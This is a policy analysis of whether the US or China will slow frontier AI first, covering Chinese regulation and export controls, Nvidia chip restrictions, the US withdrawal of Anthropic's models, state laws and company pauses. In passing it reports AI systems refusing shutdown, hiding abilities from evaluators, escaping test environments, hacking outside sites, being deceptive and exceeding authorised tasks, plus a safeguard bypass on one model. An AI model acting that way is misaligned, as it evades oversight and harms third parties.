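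Fear of foreign models is another possible cause. Officials discussed curbs on foreign access to Chinese models with AI companies in the middle of the year, and The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) links those talks partly to concern about American models such as Anthropic's Mythos. Beijing may have tightened controls because its own models had become worth protecting, because foreign ones had become dangerous, or for both reasons.

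The hypothesis implies that China would regulate more if it caught up with the United States. But the hypothesis is about political control in general, which Beijing can tighten without making any model less capable.

### Rules on use and loss of control since 2025

In March 2025 regulators adopted rules that require visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones in the file's metadata. The rules took effect that September. In 2026 the CAC penalised apps including the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI for breaking labelling rules, according to *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026). Labelling takes companies some effort and may put off some users, but it doesn't affect what a model can do.

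In December 2025, the CAC also proposed rules for human-like chatbots. Companies would have to warn users against excessive use and intervene when someone showed signs of addiction. This could reduce the time people spend with a chatbot and therefore the company's income, but here too a laboratory could still build a much better model.

China's limits on AI researchers are meant to protect the country's progress, but their net effect could be to speed it up or slow it down. Some DeepSeek employees have reportedly handed in their passports because they know things that could count as state secrets. Authorities in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, screen its potential investors and have told headhunters not to recruit its staff. Officials have also told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. These limits cut researchers off from some foreign ideas and may deter investors,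 but they also keep talented people and their knowledge in China.

Rules on AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, come closer to what worries American advocates of pacing. A policy that the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry issued in May 2026 identifies "operational loss of control" as a security risk. It requires developers to get better at detecting, interrupting and reversing improper behaviour by agents, and says users should keep the final decision. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters it would be the world's first, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

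A mandatory standard could delay the release of an agent if its developer can't show how to stop it. It would affect training less, unless officials also checked what laboratories use internally. China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, as Anthropic wants. The Standard describes a system that relies on developers' obligations, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. Officials could demand access informally, but they would first need to suspect that a laboratory had something dangerous.

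TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) has the strongest language about danger. It describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from evaluators, or broke out of test environments and attacked real systems, and it calls for prompt measures against risks to human survival. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) had already found growing worry in a Chinese standards roadmap about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

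But the same framework makes promoting AI innovation the "first priority". It encourages regulators to tolerate mistakes and let companies try new technology in controlled settings. Its list of security risks includes rogue models, but also foreign countries cutting off China's supply of chips and software. The framework offers recommendations and sets no limit on training. Officials could cite it either to restrict self-improving AI or to leave the laboratories alone.

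### Limits on exporting models

The Chinese government could stop companies from publishing open-weight models at any time. Because it allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, Webster (2026) infers in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that it did not regard any of them as an unacceptable risk. Open models have brought Chinese companies users, investors and goodwill abroad. They also suit companies that don't have enough chips to serve every customer themselves.

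In July 2026, Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. Later that month, Xi told an AI conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". But Webster notes that Xi's next point was about ensuring security and control, and that the speech ended with a call for better measures against loss of control.

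Webster doubted that fear of dissidents would lead to such limits. Running the best models at full capacity can take hardware worth millions of dollars, and anyone who used one to organise opposition would still have to reach people through a heavily monitored internet. Webster thought a growing threat of cyberattacks on Chinese interests was a more plausible trigger.

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of technologies that companies cannot export or need a licence to export. The draft would ban exports of certain AI tools for writing malicious code that could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). It would also ban exports of models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data".

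The core technology of the most advanced models, including their weights, would need a licence. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would be covered if it met any one of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic steps of arithmetic in a computer. The largest Chinese models have used about a fifth of that.
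- It has at least two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. By October only four Chinese models did, including Kimi K3.
- It ranks among the world's ten best in public evaluations of performance, usage, safety, training efficiency or some other quality.

The last condition is so broad that officials could apply it to almost any leading Chinese model. The draft is otherwise mild. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and the government has promised streamlined procedures such as automatic licences for open-source exports. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). Companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies, but the bans and licences were still a proposal on 3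 December.

None of this limits what a company may train for use in China. ChinaTalk sees an incentive to publish large models before the final rules arrive, which may speed up releases in the short run. Later, companies that could no longer share their best models abroad might lose customers and investors, leaving them less to spend on the next model. The Straits Times expects the controls to hamper development because laboratories are building ever larger models. In September, Alibaba announced plans for models with five to ten trillion parameters.

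The commerce ministry justified the draft partly by the need to keep AI under human control. ChinaTalk, however, classes the limits on frontier models and chip designs mainly as protection of intellectual property. The registration rule also covers deals that give foreigners control of Chinese technology. One such deal was Meta's December 2025 agreement to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, which was reversed after a security review led by the NDRC. Since the Chinese government guards its technology this closely, it presumably wants more of it.

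There is one sign that companies are holding back hacking capabilities. Bloomberg reported in November that new models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had weaker offensive hacking abilities, and that Alibaba had released its latest flagship model without the weights. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson connect these decisions with the draft and other official warnings. Before publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model in August, Z.ai reviewed the model's security and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems.

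The draft can't be the whole explanation. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro only a week after the draft appeared, too soon to have removed hacking material from the training data and retrained a model. Moonshot may have been responding to earlier signals, or to its own worries about misuse. Alibaba had already kept a leading model closed in the spring. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, also by Webster, attributed this to company strategy.

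The reduction was also small compared with the model's improvement over its predecessor. According to The Next Web, removing the material lowered K3.1 Pro's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, while its predecessor had scored 33%. The removal is still the closest thing in China to a limit on capability, and it fits Gao Wen's view that particular dangerous systems should be restricted while general development continues.

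### Keeping Nvidia's chips out

Beijing has done the most to slow its own laboratories by restricting foreign chips, though not for safety reasons. Global Trade Alert (2025), a database of trade measures, lists the reported restrictions. Officials discouraged the use of some foreign chips in August 2025 and told companies to drop the RTX Pro 6000D in September. They banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres in November, restricted purchases of Nvidia's H200 in January 2026, and added a gaming chip to the restrictions in May.

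For years China had complained that the United States was withholding its chips. Washington had barred the H200 from China, but then decided to let approved Chinese customers buy it, and published the new rule on 15 January. The day before, Beijing was reported to be restricting purchases of the chip.

By November, about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several big internet companies had each received about 10,000. An unofficial seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Companies would be unlikely to pay that much if Chinese chips were as good.

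The H200 is useful for training, and Chinese alternatives don't yet match it, so the restriction almost certainly slows some Chinese laboratories. The size of the delay depends on how much the chips would have increased their compute. At IFP's rate of three and a quarter months per doubling, losing a 50% increase would set a laboratory back nearly two months. Officials have tried to limit the harm. In July they told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of the chips for training, while encouraging them to run finished models on Chinese processors. Officials who wanted to hold back capability would have restricted the chips for training and allowed them for running models.

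Beijing wants to depend less on American technology and to give Chinese chip makers customers. When news of the September 2025 order broke, Nvidia's shares fell and Chinese technology shares rose (Gordon, 2025, *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges*). The rise suggests that investors weren't expecting a general retreat from AI. It doesn't show that they thought the order would help Chinese AI, because they were also responding to progress by Chinese chip designers.

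By the broad definition of a slowdown, China may have gone first here. Its government has limited an important input, against its own companies' wishes, without asking Washington for anything similar. But it is giving up some speed now in the hope that Chinese laboratories can later grow without American permission. Waiting also slows these laboratories more as their other sources of computing power shrink. Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping these chips to China, and new American limits on foreign data centres may delay the next models from Zhipu and Moonshot, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). If Beijing still refuses the chips in Hong Kong when its laboratories have few other sources, it will accept a much longer delay than it has so far.

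## What restraints have American AI companies faced so far?

Although Trump refuses to slow American AI down, in June 2026 his administration made Anthropic withdraw its two strongest models for 19 days, and then asked OpenAI to hold back its own. Both actions concerned the release of finished models. By early December, neither the federal government nor any state had limited how capable a model a company may train, and the only direct limits on training were those companies had set for themselves.

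### Who has the power to slow American AI?

The president can act fastest, mainly through export controls, which the Commerce Department runs under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. These controls cover information as well as goods. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. LawAI's 2024 memo *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* cites a letter to Nvidia in August 2022 about exports of certain chips to China and Russia.

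Export controls fit chips better than models. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, are clearly technology that can be exported. But customers who use a model over the internet never receive the weights, and it is unclear whether this remote use is an export. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote use. Software that a developer has already published is generally exempt, so the Commerce Department can do little about open-weight models after their release. It also has little power over a laboratory that trains a model and keeps it in-house, except through the laboratory's foreign employees.

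To limit training, a president would probably have to stretch some other law. The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president allocate scarce materials and tell companies which contracts to fill first. According to LawAI, the government could in theory use it to reserve chips for laboratories that meet safety conditions, or order laboratories that don't meet them to put different work first. That would be more aggressive than any past use of the act, and no president has used the power to allocate materials since the end of the Cold War.

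Emergency powers are even less promising. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers only dealings with foreigners, and only when the emergency comes largely from abroad. A section of the Communications Act of 1934 might let a president close data centres in an emergency, but no president has used it. An article in Lawfare argues that courts would probably reject both laws as a basis for reviewing AI models, because each would have to be read too broadly. It also argues that the Defense Production Act probably wouldn't fare much better.

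Congress could authorize a compulsory permit system with a new law. Without one, according to Just Security, courts would quickly block any such system that had no plausible basis in existing law. A permit system might also violate free speech protections. Courts struck down export rules on encryption software in the 1990s as unconstitutional restraints on speech, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether model weights are speech too. Courts also act only when somebody sues, and a company that needs the government's goodwill may prefer to comply.

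### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Trump signed an executive order on AI on 2 June, two months after Anthropic had shown with Mythos Preview how good AI had become at hacking. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers of the most capable models could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. Under one clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licensing of AI models.

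Ten days later, at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The company could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening.

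The two sides disagree about how serious the danger was. David Sacks, by then the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon. Sacks said the technique made the model usable as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

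More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders supported Anthropic on this point in an open letter. The government did not publicly describe a specific threat, so outsiders can't easily judge who was right. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government was applying a very strict standard. The company believes that applying the same standard to all frontier developers would essentially stop them from releasing new models.

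The order's legal basis also looked shaky. Commerce cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a rule about military intelligence, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). As an essay for the Harvard Law Review points out, the military intelligence rule concerns users from a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered foreigners from all countries.

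Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had already asked Commerce to explain its authority and criteria, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026).

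On 26 June the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organisations, according to the Atlantic Council. Under the terms Frenkel and Swanson describe in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards for these models and future ones. The Commerce Department reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

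OpenAI faced a milder restraint. Two White House offices asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. On 26 June, OpenAI released the model to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

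OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* to making this kind of process the long-term default, but said cooperating was the best way to a wider release. Altman's complaint was narrower, as he disliked "the government picking the customers" but had no objection to extensive safety testing, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

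### Is this licensing in practice?

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, calls the Trump administration's controls over AI models a de facto licensing system. He made the argument in August in the Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), and again in October in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article for Lawfare. The administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. No single step amounts to a licence, but Conner thinks the steps together do, because every company has seen what happened to Anthropic.

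People with quite different politics agree. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, calls it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

The executive order's denial does not refute this argument, because it says only that the section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing, and a later clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Commerce used one of those powers against Anthropic. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests that the process worked that summer because the government applied pressure and the laboratories probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying.

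Conner is right about how the strongest closed models reached the public in June and July. Officials gave way within three weeks in both of the summer's cases, but how strict the system will be from now on is less clear. The administration finished its framework in August but kept it secret, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release details, so outsiders don't know what would lead officials to refuse a model permanently.

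Even strict licensing of this kind, like any longer wait before release, would delay releases much more than it would slow capabilities, and it might increase the actual American lead. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues instead that the June restrictions threatened to slow American innovation and help Chinese companies develop and sell competing models. That seems more likely for sales than for research, because a foreign customer who has lost an American model overnight has a good reason to consider a Chinese one that Washington can't switch off.

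The framework gives Chinese companies another advantage. It does not restrict open models that are already public, including Chinese ones, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) concludes that American models face far more restrictions in the United States than Chinese models do.

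The June order did affect research by barring Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's best models. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the security problem, and that in the long term it would make foreign talent very hard to recruit. A permanent rule could slow American laboratories considerably, even if nobody in Washington intended it to.

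### The White House accord

Trump and the leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Despite its title, the accord is about AI in general. On 3 December, according to Reuters, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

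Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know what standards to apply. The accord is not legally binding, and the commitments due by January do not include slowing down. Auditors could still make a later slowdown easier to verify if they are allowed to see what the companies are training.

### State laws and attempts to override them

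Three states have passed laws aimed specifically at frontier developers. The details in the table come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | In force | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days |
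| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

These laws are binding, unlike the accord, but they mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes all three as transparency laws and says it is time for stricter ones. The fines are small relative to the companies' revenue. New York's law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of any such developer's revenue. The Illinois audits could have more effect if they reveal that a company is ignoring its own safety rules, but a bad audit in 2028 would come too late to influence which country slows first in the next year or so.

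States can also use their general powers against AI companies. Several state attorneys general opened investigations into OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to the Center for American Progress. The investigations could lead to penalties or to a settlement that restricts how OpenAI tests its models.

Some in Washington want to stop states from regulating AI at all. After a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules failed to become law in 2025, congressional Republicans tried that November to add a similar provision to the annual defence bill, according to LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025). State AI laws have continued to take effect.

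OpenAI has proposed a compromise in which Congress would write the main provisions of the three state laws into federal law and then override the states (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). Companies would keep roughly the duties they have now, but no state could go further. California or New York could otherwise pass a stricter law on its own, so the compromise would remove one way for the United States to slow its AI industry before Congress or the president wanted to.

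### Bills in Congress

Congress has several proposals before it, including the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would put a civilian agency in charge of overseeing frontier AI. The Center for American Progress wants a law that lets the president temporarily restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review. Such a law would give the June procedure a stronger legal basis, and officials might use it more readily because they would have less reason to fear a lawsuit.

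The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would slow capabilities more than any other proposal. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), Casar has since named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. Sanders again urged a pause and a ban in a Senate speech in early December.

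Neither ban is law. The narrower one has better prospects because it would let ordinary AI products keep improving and targets the same danger as Amodei's proposed speed limit. It would still be hard to enforce, because when AI already writes most of a laboratory's code, there is no obvious point at which its models begin to improve themselves.

### Local votes on data centres

Voters have gone further than Congress. On 3 November they sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). CNBC counted 41 measures across ten states to restrict construction. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026).

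A town can stop a particular data centre by refusing permission, which none of the state transparency laws can do. But the company can usually try another town, so the effect on the industry depends on how many places refuse and how long companies take to find other sites. A few dozen refusals probably won't delay the next generation of models, because companies will train them in data centres that are already built or well under way. If refusals spread to the places with the best sites, they could delay the generation after that.

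### What companies have done themselves

The clearest pauses in training came in July, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked other organisations' sites. Both stopped training their new models and largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress. Neither had a government order to stop or any promise from a Chinese laboratory. This suggests that a serious incident can lead companies to pause despite their fear of falling behind, at least for a short time.

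OpenAI then held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the model, which was due in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said that it fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. Customers waited some weeks longer for a new flagship, but the company kept developing models.

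Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks directly affects training. Amodei wrote in his November essay that no particular incident prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

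According to Lifland, the AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. That seems plausible, because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait and its competitors have not stopped. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress and could easily be wrong by a large factor, but even ten times as many days would be only 20 to 30. Gan's model of competing laboratories also suggests that one company slowing alone achieves much less than a rule for all of them.

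Antitrust law makes it risky for the companies to agree on such a rule privately. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Public statements in favour of the same policy are not in themselves an agreement to restrict output, so the case may fail. But it gives company lawyers a reason to object if executives want to discuss specific dates or limits.

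Amodei wants a narrow antitrust waiver, but Altman has said that safety work does not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The president may already be able to remove the antitrust obstacle. Under the Defense Production Act, he can approve voluntary agreements between companies when the agreements serve national defence, and companies acting under them have a defence against antitrust suits. LawAI lists agreeing on a pace for larger training runs as one possible use of these agreements. If Trump wanted the leading laboratories to slow together, he could try this without waiting for Congress.

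### Has Washington already gone first?

The administration has restricted some American AI companies, even though it refuses to slow the industry down. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of intervening in particular companies without clear rules. But China began restricting releases earlier, and its registration system covers far more services. The American cases are unusual because officials acted on the models' capabilities, whereas Chinese reviewers mostly check for political content. June 2026 was probably the first time either government forced a company to withdraw a frontier model because of its dangerous capabilities.

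Hostility towards Anthropic may partly explain the June order. The Pentagon had already declared the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute about military uses of its AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic*. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to models with comparable hacking abilities. But two weeks later officials asked OpenAI, with which they had no such feud, to limit GPT-5.6, so the order may still be evidence of how Washington will treat dangerous models in general.

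The fear of helping China did not prevent either action. Officials imposed unilateral restraint, though only on release, by restricting leading American companies while Chinese ones faced no matching limit. They also had reasons to keep the restrictions short. Rozenshtein notes that a long ban on a frontier model could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. When the controls ended, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles said the priority was to get the best technology "deployed as quickly and safely as possible".

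A limit on training would be a much bigger step. It would have to last for months to make much difference, and the president has no legal tool for it as convenient as a letter from the Commerce Department. So far, Beijing's restrictions on Nvidia chips have probably slowed Chinese laboratories more than Washington's actions have slowed American ones. Anthropic lost 19 days of sales of its best models, but the order did not stop it from training the next one.

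## Could chips, money or electricity slow one industry before a regulator does?

A lack of chips, money or electricity could slow either industry before a regulator does. Chinese laboratories can't get enough advanced chips, mainly because the United States restricts sales. American companies can get the chips, but they depend on investors and on electricity grids that are running out of spare capacity. If a shortage slowed one industry, its government might take the opportunity to regulate it, or might try hard to speed it up again.

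### How American chip controls hold China back

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In November 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, extended the limits to Chinese companies' units abroad. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated that rule. But a Chinese laboratory could still legally rent the same chips in someone else's data centre in Malaysia or Thailand.

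In January 2026 the Trump administration made direct purchases easier. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips with case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register capped shipments of each product to China at half of what American customers receive. Nvidia also had to pay the US government 25% of its revenue from these sales, according to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Close Beijing Summit* (2026). Ten Chinese buyers had approval by mid-May, but none had received a chip, and Beijing's own restrictions have since blocked most of these sales.

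Chip controls hardly came up when Xi visited Washington in September. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, attributed this to Beijing's growing confidence in its own chips (The Korea Times, *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit*, 2026).

On 16 November, BIS released a much broader rule, which took effect three days later, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese-owned company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. About 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design, reach the limit, and training a frontier model takes far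 more. The rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to a Chinese company. Most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence.

Chinese chip designers also lost a way to get advanced chips made. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for much of the industry, could previously check a Chinese design and manufacture it if its performance fell below the American limits. It must now presume that the limits cover any advanced Chinese design. TSMC has halted affected Chinese orders for processes of 16 nanometres and below unless the customer gets an American licence, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*. Smaller numbers mean more advanced manufacturing, and most leading AI chips use 7 nanometres or less. Some Chinese AI chip designers used TSMC's 7-nanometre process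 until the rule took effect.

Rented foreign data centres supply about a quarter of China's computing power, and the think tank IFP expects their share to reach 31% by the end of 2027, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. At IFP's rate, computing power doubles about every three and a quarter months, so losing all the rented capacity would set Chinese laboratories back by about 1.3 months now and about 1.7 months at the end of 2027.

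The leading laboratories would probably lose more than this average suggests, because the rented chips are among the best they have. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which cannot legally go to China. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, citing the White House, told Hindustan Times that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on servers in Thailand (*US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*).

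Fedasiuk thinks the rule's effect will depend on enforcement. He recalls that in the mid-2000s the Commerce Department's own lawyers concluded that the department had no authority to license computing power, so a court might reject the rule. Chinese companies can still lease data centres inside the United States, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*.

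### Can Chinese chips fill the gap?

The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80% of China's AI server market in 2026 while the foreign share falls from 34% to 21%, The Korea Times reported. But that market can't get enough chips. Huawei aims to make about 750,000 Ascend 950PR processors this year, which probably won't meet demand, and their price has risen by about 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026).

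Each Chinese chip is also less powerful. Nvidia's best chips have about four times the computing power of Huawei's best, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in UDN's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, a Taiwanese article. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, puts the ratio at five to eight and thinks it could reach 17 by 2027. He cites IFP estimates that, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's B300, American output in 2026 is about 6.89 million chips and Huawei's is between 62,000 and 160,000, or roughly 1–2% as much. Anthropic's May paper used a higher figure of 4% for Huawei against Nvidia.

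Huawei depends on SMIC, China's leading contract chip maker, which cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. SMIC instead prints these circuits in repeated passes on older machines, and many of the chips don't work. Analysts cited by UDN think China needs at least ten years to build its own extreme ultraviolet machines. According to TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry*, Chinese companies also have trouble getting high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI processors fast enough to keep them busy, and the advanced packaging that joins the memory to the processors.

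DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is more optimistic about the technology. He told investors that Chinese AI chips are only two years behind and that the real problem is a shortage of factory capacity. He expects the shortage to hold the industry back from 2026 to 2028 and to ease considerably in about five years. Chinese manufacturers plan to raise their output of advanced wafers, the silicon discs that chips are cut from, from about 30,000 a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030. Even if they succeed, the shortage will outlast the extra year or two that Amodei would like for safety work.

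### Price wars and venture funding in China

In late May, DeepSeek cut the price of its V4-Pro model by 75%. An industry insider quoted in *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (Global Times, 2026) said DeepSeek's prices were approaching the cost of the electricity it used. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026) describes price cuts of up to 99% over the six months to November. A long price war could leave the laboratories short of money for their next models.

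A lack of computing power was a bigger problem for Chinese AI companies in 2026 than a lack of demand, although they still discounted some models to win customers. A Chinese state research institute found that the average price of using a Chinese model had almost doubled since the second half of 2025, according to Global Times' *China's token prices double, usage triples amid AI application boom* (2026). Use nearly quadrupled between December and June. Tencent's cloud business raised prices for its core models by more than 430% in March, and ByteDance doubled the price of its Doubao model in June, according to The Business Times' *The AI token takeover in China* (2026). Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers for a time because its servers were near capacity, according to Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*.

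Chinese model companies don't earn much from that demand. Typical foreign models released in 2026 cost about 8.7 times as much to use as theirs, and some of the Chinese companies still lose money, so they need investors.

Chinese venture capital fundraising fell in 2024 to its lowest level in almost a decade, according to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, and venture funding fell by nearly half in early 2025. Funding then recovered. Chinese AI companies raised more than 300 billion yuan ($44.7 billion) in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to Yicai Global's *China's AI Funding Exceeds 2025 Total in First Half* (2026). By October, DeepSeek was close to raising $12 billion and Moonshot's valuation had reached about $50 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Watch Out OpenAI, Anthropic*. A lack of money therefore limits the best-known laboratories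 much less than it did, but they still can't buy chips that nobody is allowed to sell them.

China's AI boom may not last. Wang reports that Chinese investors compare it to a children's game in which players pass a flower around until a drum stops, and whoever is holding the flower loses. About 80,000 Chinese AI companies have closed in two years.

### American dependence on investors

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, Chan told a House committee in written testimony. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts spending by the biggest American technology companies at about $670 billion, or 2% of the country's economic output. The four companies Chan named have large profits from other businesses. OpenAI and the smaller companies that rent out AI computing power depend more on outside money. OpenAI was seeking up to $30 billion in October.

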